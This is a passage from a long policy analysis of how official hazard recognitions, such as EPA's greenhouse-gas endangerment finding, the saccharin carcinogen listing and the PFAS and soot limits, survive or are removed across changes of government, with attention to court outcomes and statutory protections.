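EPA's last premise is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. EPA argues that its vehicle standards were increasingly forcing a similar shift from petrol and diesel to electric vehicles.

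The EPA also says that Congress has repeatedly considered giving it explicit power over greenhouse gases and has not done so. A 2009 bill passed the House by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. When Congress did act on particular gases, it wrote specific measures, such as the phase-out of certain refrigerants in 2020 and a charge on methane emissions in 2022. In 2025 it postponed the methane charge for ten years.

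According to Kranz and colleagues, the Court in *West Virginia* ruled on how EPA regulated power plants and did not question the agency's authority over greenhouse gases. In 2007, the Court had rejected an early version of the major questions argument, for which EPA relied on the tobacco case. Congress designed the methane charge on the assumption that EPA could regulate methane, and in seventeen years it has not removed the agency's authority over vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions.

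The doctrine seems a better argument against the 2024 standards than against the finding, which does not itself require manufacturers to build electric cars. Even so, it may be one of EPA's better chances of winning, because the Court has expanded the doctrine considerably since 2007 and none of the five justices in the *Massachusetts* majority is still serving.

### Why a legal repeal can outlast a scientific one

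If EPA had repealed the finding on scientific grounds and won in court, the judges would have decided only that EPA had adequately explained its decision on the evidence it had. A later administration could have gathered newer evidence, proposed a new finding and adopted it after taking public comment.

If the Supreme Court instead rules that section 202(a) does not cover global climate change, a later EPA could not use the section to address it, even with overwhelming proof of danger, unless Congress changed the law. EPA acknowledges this, writing that scientific understanding may keep evolving but that its authority "is fixed by the terms Congress used".

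Until recently, a legal victory might have been less permanent. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and a later administration could often adopt a different reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must find the statute's "single, best meaning" for themselves. Kranz and colleagues think EPA framed its argument this way to bind later administrations.

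The repeal is not yet permanent in this way, because only a court can make it so. Until then, a later EPA could reverse it through ordinary rulemaking. The strategy is also risky for the present EPA. If the Supreme Court confirms that the Act covers greenhouse gases from vehicles, that reading will bind future administrations too, and opponents of the finding will have to return to the scientific case that EPA set aside.

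A victory for EPA would probably affect more than vehicle rules, because the Clean Air Act's sections on power plants and on oil and gas facilities use similar language. It could also bring legal trouble for the companies it seems to help. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked federal nuisance suits over power plants' carbon dioxide because the Act had already given EPA the job of regulating it. If the Act did not give EPA that job, the basis for blocking such suits would be weaker. Kranz and colleagues report that industry mostly did not ask for the repeal, and that many commenters worried about lawsuits and new state rules.

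### The case in court

Challenges to the repeal must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Public-health and environmental groups sued on 18 February 2026, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, as did 18 young people in a separate case. An electric-vehicle trade association sued two days later, and 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties sued on 19 March. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

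The court has moved slowly. On 22 April it set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main written arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a post by a blogger who supports the repeal and has followed the docket. In May some challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal while the case continued.

On 29 July a large group of states, cities and environmental organisations asked for a 30-day pause so that EPA could redo its futility analysis. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion, in which they say EPA replaced the analysis after the proposal and used methods and data it had not disclosed. Menton dismisses the complaint as a trivial delaying tactic. It may well be useful for delay, but it is not trivial, because the modelling is the main factual support for the futility argument. EPA says it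 did the new modelling to evaluate what commenters had submitted.

In mid-August the court had still not decided the motions or set a schedule for the main arguments. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website sceptical of mainstream climate science, criticised this delay. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk expects it to reach the Supreme Court.

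How long the repeal lasts could depend on when the Supreme Court rules. In the blog post *What's Up With The Endangerment Finding Litigation?*, Menton (2026) says the biggest risk to the administration's position is that the Court may not rule before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A new administration could then stop defending the repeal and start restoring the finding. Delay also hurts the challengers, because the vehicle standards remain repealed unless the court suspends the rule.

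| Possible outcome | Effect on the finding | What a later EPA could do |
|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court holds that section 202(a) does not cover global climate change, or that Congress did not speak clearly enough | It stays repealed | Nothing under this section without a new law |
| The courts reject EPA's reading of the law but accept futility as a reason to repeal the standards | It returns, without the existing vehicle standards | Write new standards supported by a new analysis |
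| The courts reject all of EPA's grounds | It returns, with the vehicle standards | Keep or revise the standards, or attempt a repeal on scientific grounds |
| The courts send the rule back because of a procedural fault | It returns if they cancel the repeal, but not if they leave the rule in force while EPA corrects it | Restore or keep the finding through ordinary rulemaking |
| No final ruling comes before January 2029 | It stays repealed for the time being, unless a court suspends the rule | Propose to restore it |

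EPA wrote the rule so that each legal ground would support the repeal on its own. If the courts accept EPA's definition of air pollution, discrediting the futility modelling will not restore the finding. EPA could also win on the narrower ground that new American vehicles contribute too little. That would probably constrain a later EPA less, because it could try to show with different figures that they contribute enough.

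## Durability, rigidity and justified removal

The durability of an official recognition is the probability that it survives a change of government when the evidence about the hazard has not changed. A carcinogen list with a durability of 90 percent would lose, on average, one sound entry in ten each time a new party took office.

Rigidity, unlike durability, applies to entries whose supporting evidence has collapsed. It is the probability that they stay on the list anyway. A good system would have high durability and low rigidity, but a law banning all removals would maximise both. Most protections that work by making removal slow or expensive probably raise both to some extent.

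An official classification can last without being enforced or correct. Tobacco smoke stayed on the federal carcinogen list while nobody was running CDC's smoking office. The mistaken view of smoking as a habituation survived three changes of party in the White House.

Anyone applying these definitions has to judge whether the evidence has really changed, and a government that removes a hazard often says it has. The artificial sweetener saccharin is a useful test because both the government's reasons for removing it and the objections are on record.

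### Saccharin

The federal Report on Carcinogens listed saccharin in 1981, after studies in which it caused bladder tumours in rats. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* (1996), a consensus review, reported that sodium saccharin consistently produced these tumours only in male rats that consumed it from birth throughout their lives. Most tests found that it did not damage genes. One theory is that large doses form microscopic crystals with protein in the male rat's urine, which has unusually high sodium and pH. The crystals would injure the bladder, and the cells that multiply in response would give tumours more chances to develop. If that is right, the rat tumours may be weak evidence of a risk to people, whose urine is different.

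The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *New Scientific Review of Saccharin to Be Discussed* (1997) announced an open meeting at which a panel of the National Toxicology Program's scientific advisers would review the data. The panel voted four to three against removing saccharin from the programme's list of carcinogens, according to *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, a statement by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group whose director spoke at the meeting. IARC's *Saccharin and its salts* (1999) then moved saccharin to the group of agents IARC cannot classify, because IARC judged that the mechanism found in rats does not operate in humans. The federal programme removed saccharin from its list in May 2000. Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute that issued the list, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*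 that the original listing had been prudent, and that people had used saccharin for decades without a rise in cancer rates.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest called the removal a serious mistake. It pointed to animal studies that found tumours in other organs, including the lungs and ovaries, and to a National Cancer Institute study of people. The close vote suggests that informed scientists could disagree. Even so, the removal looks justified, because the new evidence undermined the reason for the listing and an international body outside US government control had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. The Clinton administration was in office throughout the review, so a change of government cannot explain the result. A durable system should allow removals like this one, and they should not count against the list's durability.

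Other official records of saccharin took longer to change. Later in 2000, President Clinton signed a law that ended the warning labels on products containing it. California removed it from its own list on 6 April 2001. KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010) reports that EPA kept it on a list of hazardous wastes until 2010, although food and drink companies had petitioned for its removal in 2003. The waste list was therefore much more rigid than the carcinogen list. The ten-year lag probably did little harm in this case, but it would matter more for a substance that hospitals or manufacturers badly needed.

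### Calculating survival

The simplest way to estimate how long records last is to assume that each has the same chance of removal every year. If that chance is *p*, the share still in place after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 5 percent yearly chance would remove about a third of the records over eight years, or two presidential terms, since 0.95⁸ is about 0.66.

An average removal rate does not show when removal is most likely. Suppose a record faces a 1 percent chance of removal in an ordinary year but a 30 percent chance in the year a hostile government takes office. Over eight years with one such change, its chance of survival is 0.99⁷ × 0.70, or about 65 percent. That is almost the same as before, but a researcher who watched only the seven ordinary years would think the record was nearly safe. Its durability, meaning its chance of surviving the change of government, is 70 percent. For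 this reason, studies of durability need to cover several changes of party.

### How long agencies and programmes last

Nobody seems to have compiled survival statistics for hazard listings. The closest substitutes are political scientists' studies of federal agencies and programmes.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) tests the belief that government agencies live forever. Herbert Kaufman had earlier found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but his sample left out any agency both created and closed between 1923 and 1973, which made agencies look more durable than they were. A study of hazard lists would make the same mistake if it traced the history of only the entries listed today.

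Lewis instead used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. The article reports this as 62 percent, but its counts give 59 percent. Lewis observed the agencies for a total of 6,550 agency-years, so the average yearly chance of termination was about 3.8 percent, not far below the 5 percent in the example above.

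Lewis then estimated how different conditions changed that chance.

| Condition | Effect on an agency's yearly chance of termination |
|---|---|
| The president belongs to a different party from the one who was in office at its creation | Up about 67 percent |
| One party controls both the White House and Congress | About double |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half |
| Control has passed from one party entirely to the other | Up 236 percent |

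The last figure may be too low, because Lewis seems to have added percentages that the statistical model would multiply. Whatever the exact figure, the pattern supports a definition of durability that focuses on changes of government.

A statute also has a large effect. If it halved the yearly chance of removal for hazard records as well, from 5 to 2.5 percent, the chance of a record surviving eight years would rise from 66 to 82 percent. But Lewis did not study hazard records, and Congress may give statutes to the agencies that already have the most support.

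Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did similar work on federal domestic programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was in more danger when the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, summarising their results in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, said that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially during its first decade, when it is most vulnerable. At that rate, between 60 and 66 percent would reach their tenth year intact. Nearly all official AI risk categories are still in their first decade.

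These figures are only a rough guide to hazard records. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and some of its functions, even when another body took over the rest. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and gave its remaining work to a new board. A hazard finding can likewise outlast the office that wrote it, or be withdrawn while that office still exists, as the endangerment finding was.

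### Several records of the same hazard

Governments often recognise a hazard in more than one record, which should make it less likely to lose recognition entirely. How much less likely depends on whether the records can be removed separately. If three records each face a 30 percent chance of removal and the chances are independent, the probability of losing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If a single decision would remove all three, the probability is 30 percent, the same as with one record.

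Most real cases fall in between. Let *c* be the chance that one decision removes all three records, and *q* the chance that each record is lost independently if that does not happen. The probability of losing all three is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³. The table varies *c* and adjusts *q* to keep each record's total chance of removal at 30 percent.

| Chance that one decision removes all three | Chance of losing all three |
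|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% |

Even a modest chance that a single decision could remove every record accounts for almost all of the risk of losing them all. A fourth or fifth record would barely help if the same decision could remove it too.

California's saccharin listing shows how records depend on one another. OEHHA's *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001*, a notice from the state office that keeps the list, explains that saccharin was originally listed under a state law requiring California to list chemicals that IARC or the National Toxicology Program has identified as carcinogens. Once both had reversed that identification, California could remove saccharin within about a year. The link made the state's list less rigid, and using two sources gave it some protection against a bad decision by either one. But a state list that copied only the federal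 programme would add very little durability against a hostile federal government.

### How removals fare in court

When an agency removes a hazard's recognition through a formal rule, opponents can sue, so the government's record in court is some evidence of how well ordinary administrative law protects recognition. Most available figures cover federal policy in general, and only a few of the cases involve a hazard finding.

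The fullest count of the first Trump administration's wins and losses in court is the *Roundup* kept by the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University that filed briefs in several of the cases. It covers suits over agency policies, but not those over executive orders that took effect by themselves. The Institute counted a case as a loss if a court ruled against the agency or if the agency withdrew the policy after a suit. In the latest count, which includes later reversals and stops in April 2022, the administration had won 57 cases and lost 188, a success rate of 23 percent. Brookings' *Trump's Deregulatory Efforts Keep Losing in Court* puts the average success rate for federal agencies at 69 percent across eleven earlier studies.

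The gap is real, but comparing those two numbers probably exaggerates it. The earlier studies counted different kinds of cases, and an agency may withdraw a policy for reasons other than fear of losing. A study of major rules allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same method for each administration. According to its authors' summary on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, courts fully upheld 63 percent of the challenged rules from the Clinton administration and 31 percent of those from Trump's first term. That is still a fall of half, though the study includes rules that added regulation as well as rules that cut it.

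Many of the first-term losses were for faults an agency could fix by taking more care. Bloomberg Law reports that 78 losses involved an inadequate explanation and 26 involved violations of notice-and-comment requirements. Agencies' success rates differed little by type of issue, from 24 percent on notice and comment to 30 percent on statutory authority. On that record, purely legal arguments like those EPA now makes about greenhouse gases had only a slightly better chance than the rest.

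*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) concludes from the first-term cases that judicial review is a real check on what presidents can do through agencies. Part of its effect comes from delay. Davis Noll, then the Institute's litigation director, told Bloomberg Law as the term ended that the biggest rules were still in litigation, which made it easier for the next administration to reverse them. Courts can therefore protect a recognition for four years without a final ruling on it.

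The second term looks similar in the lower courts. EconoTimes' *Trump Policy Lawsuits Top 1,000 as Courts Block Actions in Many Cases* reported in November 2026 that plaintiffs had won some relief in 66 percent of the cases with a ruling, according to a tracker kept by the legal journal Just Security. This figure covers suits over all kinds of policy and includes temporary orders. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) reported that judges had found arbitrary and capricious conduct in 52 cases by mid-September 2025 and in 68 cases two months later.

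Above the Law's *How Trump's True Believer Judges Are Warping the Federal Courts* (2026) reports government success rates of 41 percent in district courts, 45 percent in appeals courts and 84 percent at the Supreme Court. Many of the Supreme Court victories were emergency orders, which the justices issue without full argument, so they are a poor guide to how the Court would finally interpret the Clean Air Act. Still, they suggest that an early victory for challengers is weak evidence that a hazard's official recognition will last.

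Court figures also exclude removals that nobody challenges. According to Notice & Comment, opponents sued over 76 percent of EPA's major rules but only 18 percent of those from the Department of Health and Human Services. Removals by deletion or by dismissing staff often involve no rule.

### The argument for easy removal

So far this section has treated durability as a good thing. A critic could object that protecting a hazard list from the next government is undemocratic, and might argue as follows:

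1. Hazard lists contain value judgements as well as facts.
2. Early lists contain mistakes.
3. Voters must be able to change policy by changing the government.
4. Removing a hazard from a list should therefore be easy.

The first premise is partly true. Whether saccharin caused tumours in rats is a factual question, but somebody also had to decide how much animal evidence justifies warning people. Olden called the 1981 listing "prudent", which expresses a preference for false alarms over missed dangers. Voters can reasonably disagree with that preference, which is a reason to state the standard of evidence openly and let elected officials change it. It does not justify letting officials drop individual entries while the standard stays the same.

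The saccharin case also supports the second premise, and a list in a new field will probably contain more mistakes than an old one. But an election provides no evidence about which entries are mistaken. If removal were easy for everyone, officials could delete sound entries as quickly as they corrected errors, and the entries that cost industry the most would be at the greatest risk of deletion. The premise supports a system that responds well to evidence, which means one with low rigidity.

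The argument's third premise is its most persuasive. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, discuss the long-standing legal principle that a legislature may not pass an unrepealable statute, because one majority should not bind the next. They define entrenchment, at its most general, as making political change harder than it otherwise would or should be, and argue that formal rules are only one way to do this. For example, a coalition that wants its climate policy to outlast its time in power could seek a constitutional amendment or an unrepealable statute, or rewrite election rules to keep its side in office. It could also create tradable emission permits, so that the firms holding them have a reason to defend the policy, or give broad powers to a sympathetic agency such as the EPA. Levinson and Sachs see these methods as near substitutes and doubt that the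 law has a good reason to condemn only the formal ones.

Franklin Roosevelt used the less formal kind of entrenchment for Social Security, boasting that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Levinson and Sachs take the remark from *Three Degrees of Entrenchment*, a manuscript by the sociologist Paul Starr, whose three degrees are power, policy and structure. A hazard list that nobody could change would be an entrenched policy.

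How much this matters depends on what the recognition triggers. A new government can cancel a programme on heat deaths and leave the page of heat-death figures online, so keeping the page doesn't limit what voters can change. But a formal finding like the one on greenhouse gases obliges a government to regulate even if it won an election by promising not to, so the critic's complaint is fair here. One remedy is for Congress to loosen the link between the finding and the duty to regulate, which would let voters change the policy without anyone having to deny the danger.

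### Protecting the procedure instead of the list

Defenders of durable recognition can reply that the law should protect the procedure and the evidence required for removal, but leave the list itself open to change. An agency could remove any hazard if it showed publicly that the evidence met a stated test. Delisting criteria in some statutes already work roughly this way. Under such a rule, saccharin would still have come off the Report on Carcinogens, but EPA could not have deleted its pages on heat deaths without offering evidence against their content.

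The reply only partly answers the charge of entrenchment. Political scientists have long argued that coalitions design administrative procedures to "stack the deck" for their preferred outcomes, as Levinson and Sachs note. In Starr's terms, the defender has moved from entrenching a policy to entrenching a structure, which could last even longer. The reply still holds because a later majority can change the procedure or strike out an entry by passing an ordinary law, which an unrepealable statute would prevent. In the US Senate, though, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the procedure would still constrain a new government considerably.

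Procedures can also make a list rigid. If an agency may add a chemical on suggestive animal evidence but must prove it harmless before removing it, mistakes will accumulate. Using the same standard of evidence for adding and removing chemicals would prevent this. A deadline for answering petitions would also help, since EPA took seven years to decide on saccharin.

Evasion is a harder problem, because a rule about evidence constrains only an agency that removes a hazard on evidential grounds. EPA repealed the endangerment finding without relying on the science. To prevent this, Congress would have to say plainly in the statute that the agency has authority over the hazard. Lewis makes a compatible suggestion. Because governments close agencies so often, supporters of a policy may protect it better with specific statutory language, administrative procedures or budget rules than with an agency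 built to resist political control.

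## Protection by statute: lists, removal conditions and bans on weakening

Lewis advises protecting a policy with specific statutory language, which leaves open what that language should be. A statute can specify which hazards are listed, the conditions for removing one, the duty that follows from listing, and who may sue over any of these. Few laws specify all four. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act attached a duty to the endangerment finding but set no conditions for withdrawing it, so EPA could repeal the finding by reinterpreting the law.

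### Power plants and the air toxics list

Section 112 of the same Act deals with toxic air pollutants such as mercury. The 1970 version let EPA decide which pollutants to list, and over the next eighteen years EPA listed eight and set standards for seven. In 1990 Congress wrote more than a hundred pollutants into the Act. It also told EPA to list the kinds of plant that emit them and to set strict limits for each kind. Existing plants must generally do as well as the average of the cleanest 12 percent.

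For power plants, Congress first required EPA to study the danger from their emissions, and to regulate them under section 112 only if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in December 2000, a month before Bill Clinton left office, and put coal- and oil-fired plants on the list. In March 2005, under George W. Bush, it reversed the finding and took them off. It then used another section of the Act to set a national cap on mercury from coal plants, with allowances that plant owners could trade. The Congressional Research Service's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects EPA's Mercury Rules* describes this as a move from a stricter, less flexible system to a looser, more flexible one.

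The obstacle was section 112(c)(9), which sets the criteria for delisting. For a pollutant like mercury, whose listed harms do not include cancer, EPA "may delete any source category" only after determining that emissions from every source in the category are low enough to protect public health "with an ample margin of safety", and that no source's emissions harm the environment. EPA admitted that it had made neither determination. It argued that the criteria did not apply to power plants, because a finding that regulation was not "appropriate and necessary" automatically undid the listing. It also claimed an inherent power to reverse its own decisions.

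In *State of New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that the special provision for power plants governs only how they get onto the list, and that where Congress wanted to exempt them from other parts of section 112, it did so explicitly. An agency can normally reverse its own decisions, but Congress had limited that freedom here, and EPA could not explain why its theory would not also let it ignore the criteria for every other industry. EPA also complained that it would be "anomalous" to wait for a court order to correct its own mistake. The judges replied that Congress had instead been worried about EPA's decades of failure to regulate.

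The judges never considered whether mercury from power plants is dangerous, which made the protection strong but also shows how rigid it is. The Washington Legal Foundation's *New Jersey v. EPA* records the group's argument that these emissions pose no hazard to public health and that other programmes deal with any risk. Even if the group had been right about nearly every plant, a single plant with emissions above the safe level would have kept the whole category on the list. The test for removal is also much harder to meet than the test for listing. The EU AI Act also sets conditions for removing high-risk uses from its list, but they are less strict.

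Section 112 also bars court challenges to the listing of a kind of plant until EPA issues emission standards for it. It doesn't delay challenges to a removal, so New Jersey and its allies could challenge the removal at once.

The victory in court did not bring quick protection, because EPA issued mercury limits for power plants only in 2012. But the protection lasted. In 2020 the first Trump administration again withdrew the "appropriate and necessary" finding, but it acknowledged that under the 2008 ruling the plants stayed on the list and the limits stayed in force. In April 2025 President Trump left the list unchanged and used a different provision, which lets a president exempt plants for up to two years if the technology is unavailable and national security requires it. He exempted dozens of coal plants from stricter limits that EPA had adopted in 2024.

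### Air conditioners and the date protection starts

Unlike delisting criteria, an anti-backsliding clause forbids a weaker standard whatever the agency has found. The clearest ruling on such a clause concerns air conditioners. The question in that case comes up with every protective rule, even though inefficient air conditioners are not a hazard in the usual sense.

In January 2001, as Clinton was leaving office, the Department of Energy published a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient than the existing minimum. The Bush administration suspended the rule before it took effect and in 2002 replaced it with one requiring a 20 percent improvement. The law on appliance standards bars the energy secretary from adopting any amended standard that "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a product. The department argued that it had not weakened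 any standard, because the 30 percent rule had never taken effect and 20 percent was still better than the old minimum.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a group of states and others sued. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held that the clause protects a standard from the day the department publishes it. Otherwise a new administration could suspend any standard it disliked and then replace it with a weaker one. The 30 percent standard applied from 2006.

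This ruling matters most right after an election, because outgoing administrations publish many rules in their last weeks. The rigidity of the clause is also hardest to defend then, because an incoming government cannot undo a hasty rule of this kind without Congress's help, even if it can show that the rule was a mistake.

### PFAS in drinking water

EPA is now testing a similar clause in the Safe Drinking Water Act. PFAS are long-lasting synthetic chemicals that studies have linked to certain cancers, liver damage and low birth weight. In April 2024 EPA adopted limits on six of them: 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, 10 for PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA, and a combined formula for mixtures that also covers PFBS. EPA expected the whole rule to prevent 9,614 deaths over the following decades (Vargas 2026, *EPA’s Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*). The Trump administration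 plans to keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, with two more years to comply, and to withdraw the rest.

The Act requires EPA to review each drinking-water regulation at least every six years. Any revision "shall maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns on toxic chemicals, argues that the plan almost certainly breaches this clause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

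In September 2025 EPA asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the limits on the four chemicals, joining utilities and industry, which had already sued over the 2024 rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* gives the dates. On 12 January 2026 the court refused to cancel the limits without full argument, because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". In March it refused to put that part of the case on hold. EPA then proposed on 18 May to repeal the limits itself, which Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water* describes as a way to get what it had failed to win in court. The court heard argument on the 2024 rule in September. According to Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, neither the repeal nor the two-year extension was final on 21 November, so the 2024 requirements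 still stood.

EPA objects to the limits on procedural grounds. Before limiting a chemical, it must make a "determination to regulate", which involves finding that the chemical may harm health, that it occurs in water systems at worrying levels, and that a limit would meaningfully reduce the risk. The Act lets EPA propose the limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2023 EPA proposed the determinations and the limits together and took one round of public comments on both. It now reads "determination" to mean the final determination, which would require two consecutive rounds of comments. As with greenhouse gases, EPA does not dispute the evidence. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) states that the agency has not reassessed its findings and is not seeking comments on the health risks.

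EPA argues that the anti-backsliding clause for drinking water covers the revision of a lawful regulation, not the withdrawal of an unlawful one. The clause does not apply when a court cancels a regulation, and EPA thinks the same should be true when the agency discovers the error itself. But courts are independent of the agency. If EPA could avoid the clause by declaring that its predecessors broke the law, the clause would not restrain any administration that wanted to avoid it. The judges in the similar 2008 mercury case held that EPA could correct its own mistake only through the delisting process or a court order. However, the difference in wording gives EPA some support, because the mercury provision governs the deletion of "any source category", while the drinking-water clause mentions only a "revision".

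EPA's fallback argument is that withdrawing the limits would "maintain" protection, because utilities do not have to meet them until 2029 and so they protect nobody yet. EPA relies on a 2003 decision in which the D.C. Circuit accepted that the clause preserves the protection a limit "actually provides". The Department of Energy lost with much the same argument about air conditioners, though under a different statute and in a different court. If EPA is right, the clause does not protect a new limit until its compliance date. The period between adoption and compliance is five years in this case and will nearly always include a presidential election. EPA could also prolong that period by postponing the compliance date, as it is proposing to do for PFOA and PFOS.

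In 2023, the D.C. Circuit held that EPA could not withdraw its determination to regulate perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel, even though EPA said it was acting on newer scientific information. EPA now distinguishes its PFAS determinations from that case by saying they were legally defective from the start. If both positions stand, EPA would, oddly, be unable to drop a determination because of new evidence but able to drop one because it had reread the statute, as it might after a change of government.

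Vargas points to a narrower option, in which EPA would withdraw the limits but keep the determinations, since its legal argument is about when it proposed the limits. The Supreme Court held in a 2020 case about young immigrants that an agency ending a policy as unlawful must consider keeping the lawful parts. Keeping the determinations would preserve EPA's formal recognition of the four chemicals and its duty to propose new limits.

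The practical case for repeal is cost, which utilities pass on to customers. EPA estimates that repeal would save $11.6 million a year and forgo health benefits worth $6.7 million. Those figures cover only PFHxS, because EPA lacked good data on how often the other chemicals occur. By a rougher calculation, dropping the limits on PFNA, HFPO-DA and the mixtures could save about $82 million a year, but there is no matching estimate of the health benefits lost. Congress could reasonably weigh such costs differently, but EPA has not made them the legal basis for the repeal.

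### Soot and the government's change of sides

Fine particles, or soot, contribute to heart attacks and asthma. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set a limit "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2020 the first Trump administration kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, after EPA's outside scientific advisers had failed to agree. EPA lowered the limit to 9 in 2024, after newer studies had appeared and the advisers had all agreed that 12 was too high. Industry groups and a coalition of states led by Kentucky sued.

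EPA defended the new limit in court in December 2024. After the change of government, it told the court it planned to replace the limit, but in November 2025 it asked the judges to cancel it and called any future rulemaking "irrelevant". Wright, a lawyer who wrote about the case, quotes EPA's motion, in which the agency "confesses error" and asks for a decision before 7 February 2026, its deadline for designating which areas met the new limit. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the request as part of a pattern in which the administration asks courts to cancel rules to avoid notice and comment.

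EPA's main argument was now that even early revisions of its air standards need a "thorough review". The Act requires it to complete such a review every five years and, in the next sentence, allows it to revise the standards "earlier or more frequently". EPA had updated only part of the science before lowering the limit. It also argued that it should have considered cost.

In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*, decided on 26 June 2026, all three D.C. Circuit judges refused to extend the word "thorough" from the statute's sentence on five-year reviews to the next sentence, where Congress had left it out. They reasoned that adding it would stop EPA from responding promptly to new science, although the reviews are meant to keep the limits up to date. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when setting these limits, and the judges applied the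 same rule to revising them.

The judges found EPA's legal arguments wrong, but they did not hold that an agency can never have its own rule cancelled by confessing error, so a better argument might have succeeded. Kentucky, the industry groups and EPA all wanted the limit gone, and the court heard a defence of it only because the states and health groups had joined the case in 2024.

The ruling doesn't protect the limit of 9 either. A lawyer at Bracewell (2026) observes that EPA, too, can now reconsider the limit early without a thorough review. It would still have to take comments, justify a weaker limit on health grounds and explain any important departure from its scientific advisers' recommendations. The Kentucky Attorney General has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, as have business groups in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber v. EPA*. Both argue that EPA should at least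 be able to consider cost when deciding whether to revise a limit early.

EPA had not made the area designations when the court ruled. Until it does, states with dirty air don't have to write plans for meeting the new limit. Health groups and a coalition of states and cities sued over the missing designations in April 2026, under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets anyone sue EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

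### The National Climate Assessment

A legal duty is easier to fulfil in name only when the statute gives little detail. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the government to send the president and Congress an assessment of climate change and other global changes at least every four years. The assessment must discuss the effects on agriculture, health, water and other subjects, and project trends for the next 25 to 100 years. The fifth edition, called the National Climate Assessment like the earlier ones, came out in November 2023.

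In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the sixth National Climate Assessment, telling them it was re-evaluating the report's scope. That summer it took down the website that held the earlier editions. Pacenza and colleagues call this the most notable removal of climate information in the administration's first six months.

Neither step clearly broke the Act. The next assessment is not due until November 2027. The Act doesn't specify who must write it, how long it must be or whether independent scientists must review it, and the section that requires the assessment doesn't mention a website. An administration could probably meet the Act's literal requirements with a short report by authors it had picked for their views.

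Courts can enforce the deadline. The first assessment appeared in 2000, and George W. Bush's administration missed the 2004 deadline for the next one. Environmental groups sued in 2006, and in August 2007 a federal judge in California ordered the government to deliver it by the end of May 2008, which it did, about three and a half years late. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the 1990 law has no provision for such suits, so the groups had to rely on general administrative law. A similar delay from 2027 would run past the end of the current presidential term.

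### When Congress removes the protection

These clauses all bind agencies, but Congress can override any of them with a new law. In 2010 a judge restored federal protection to grey wolves in the northern Rocky Mountains because the government had not followed the rules for taking them off the endangered species list. In 2011 Congress used a short paragraph in a budget act to order the government to reissue the delisting regardless of any other law, and to bar courts from reviewing it. Congress could remove chemicals from a hazard list in the same way.

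Repeal can also be sensible when a law is too rigid. The Delaney clause of 1958 banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban saccharin in 1977, Congress suspended the ban within months and required a warning label instead. In 1992 an appeals court held that the clause also barred EPA from allowing certain pesticide residues in processed food, however small the cancer risk. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm. The clause lasted for decades, but it made exceptions so difficult that Congress repeatedly had to make them itself.

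The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress an easier way to overturn recent agency rules than ordinary repeal. For about 60 working days after receiving a rule, Congress can overturn it with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and senators cannot filibuster. If a rule arrives late in a session, the period restarts in the next one, so a new Congress and president can overturn rules issued in the previous administration's last months. Once a rule has been overturned, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorises it.

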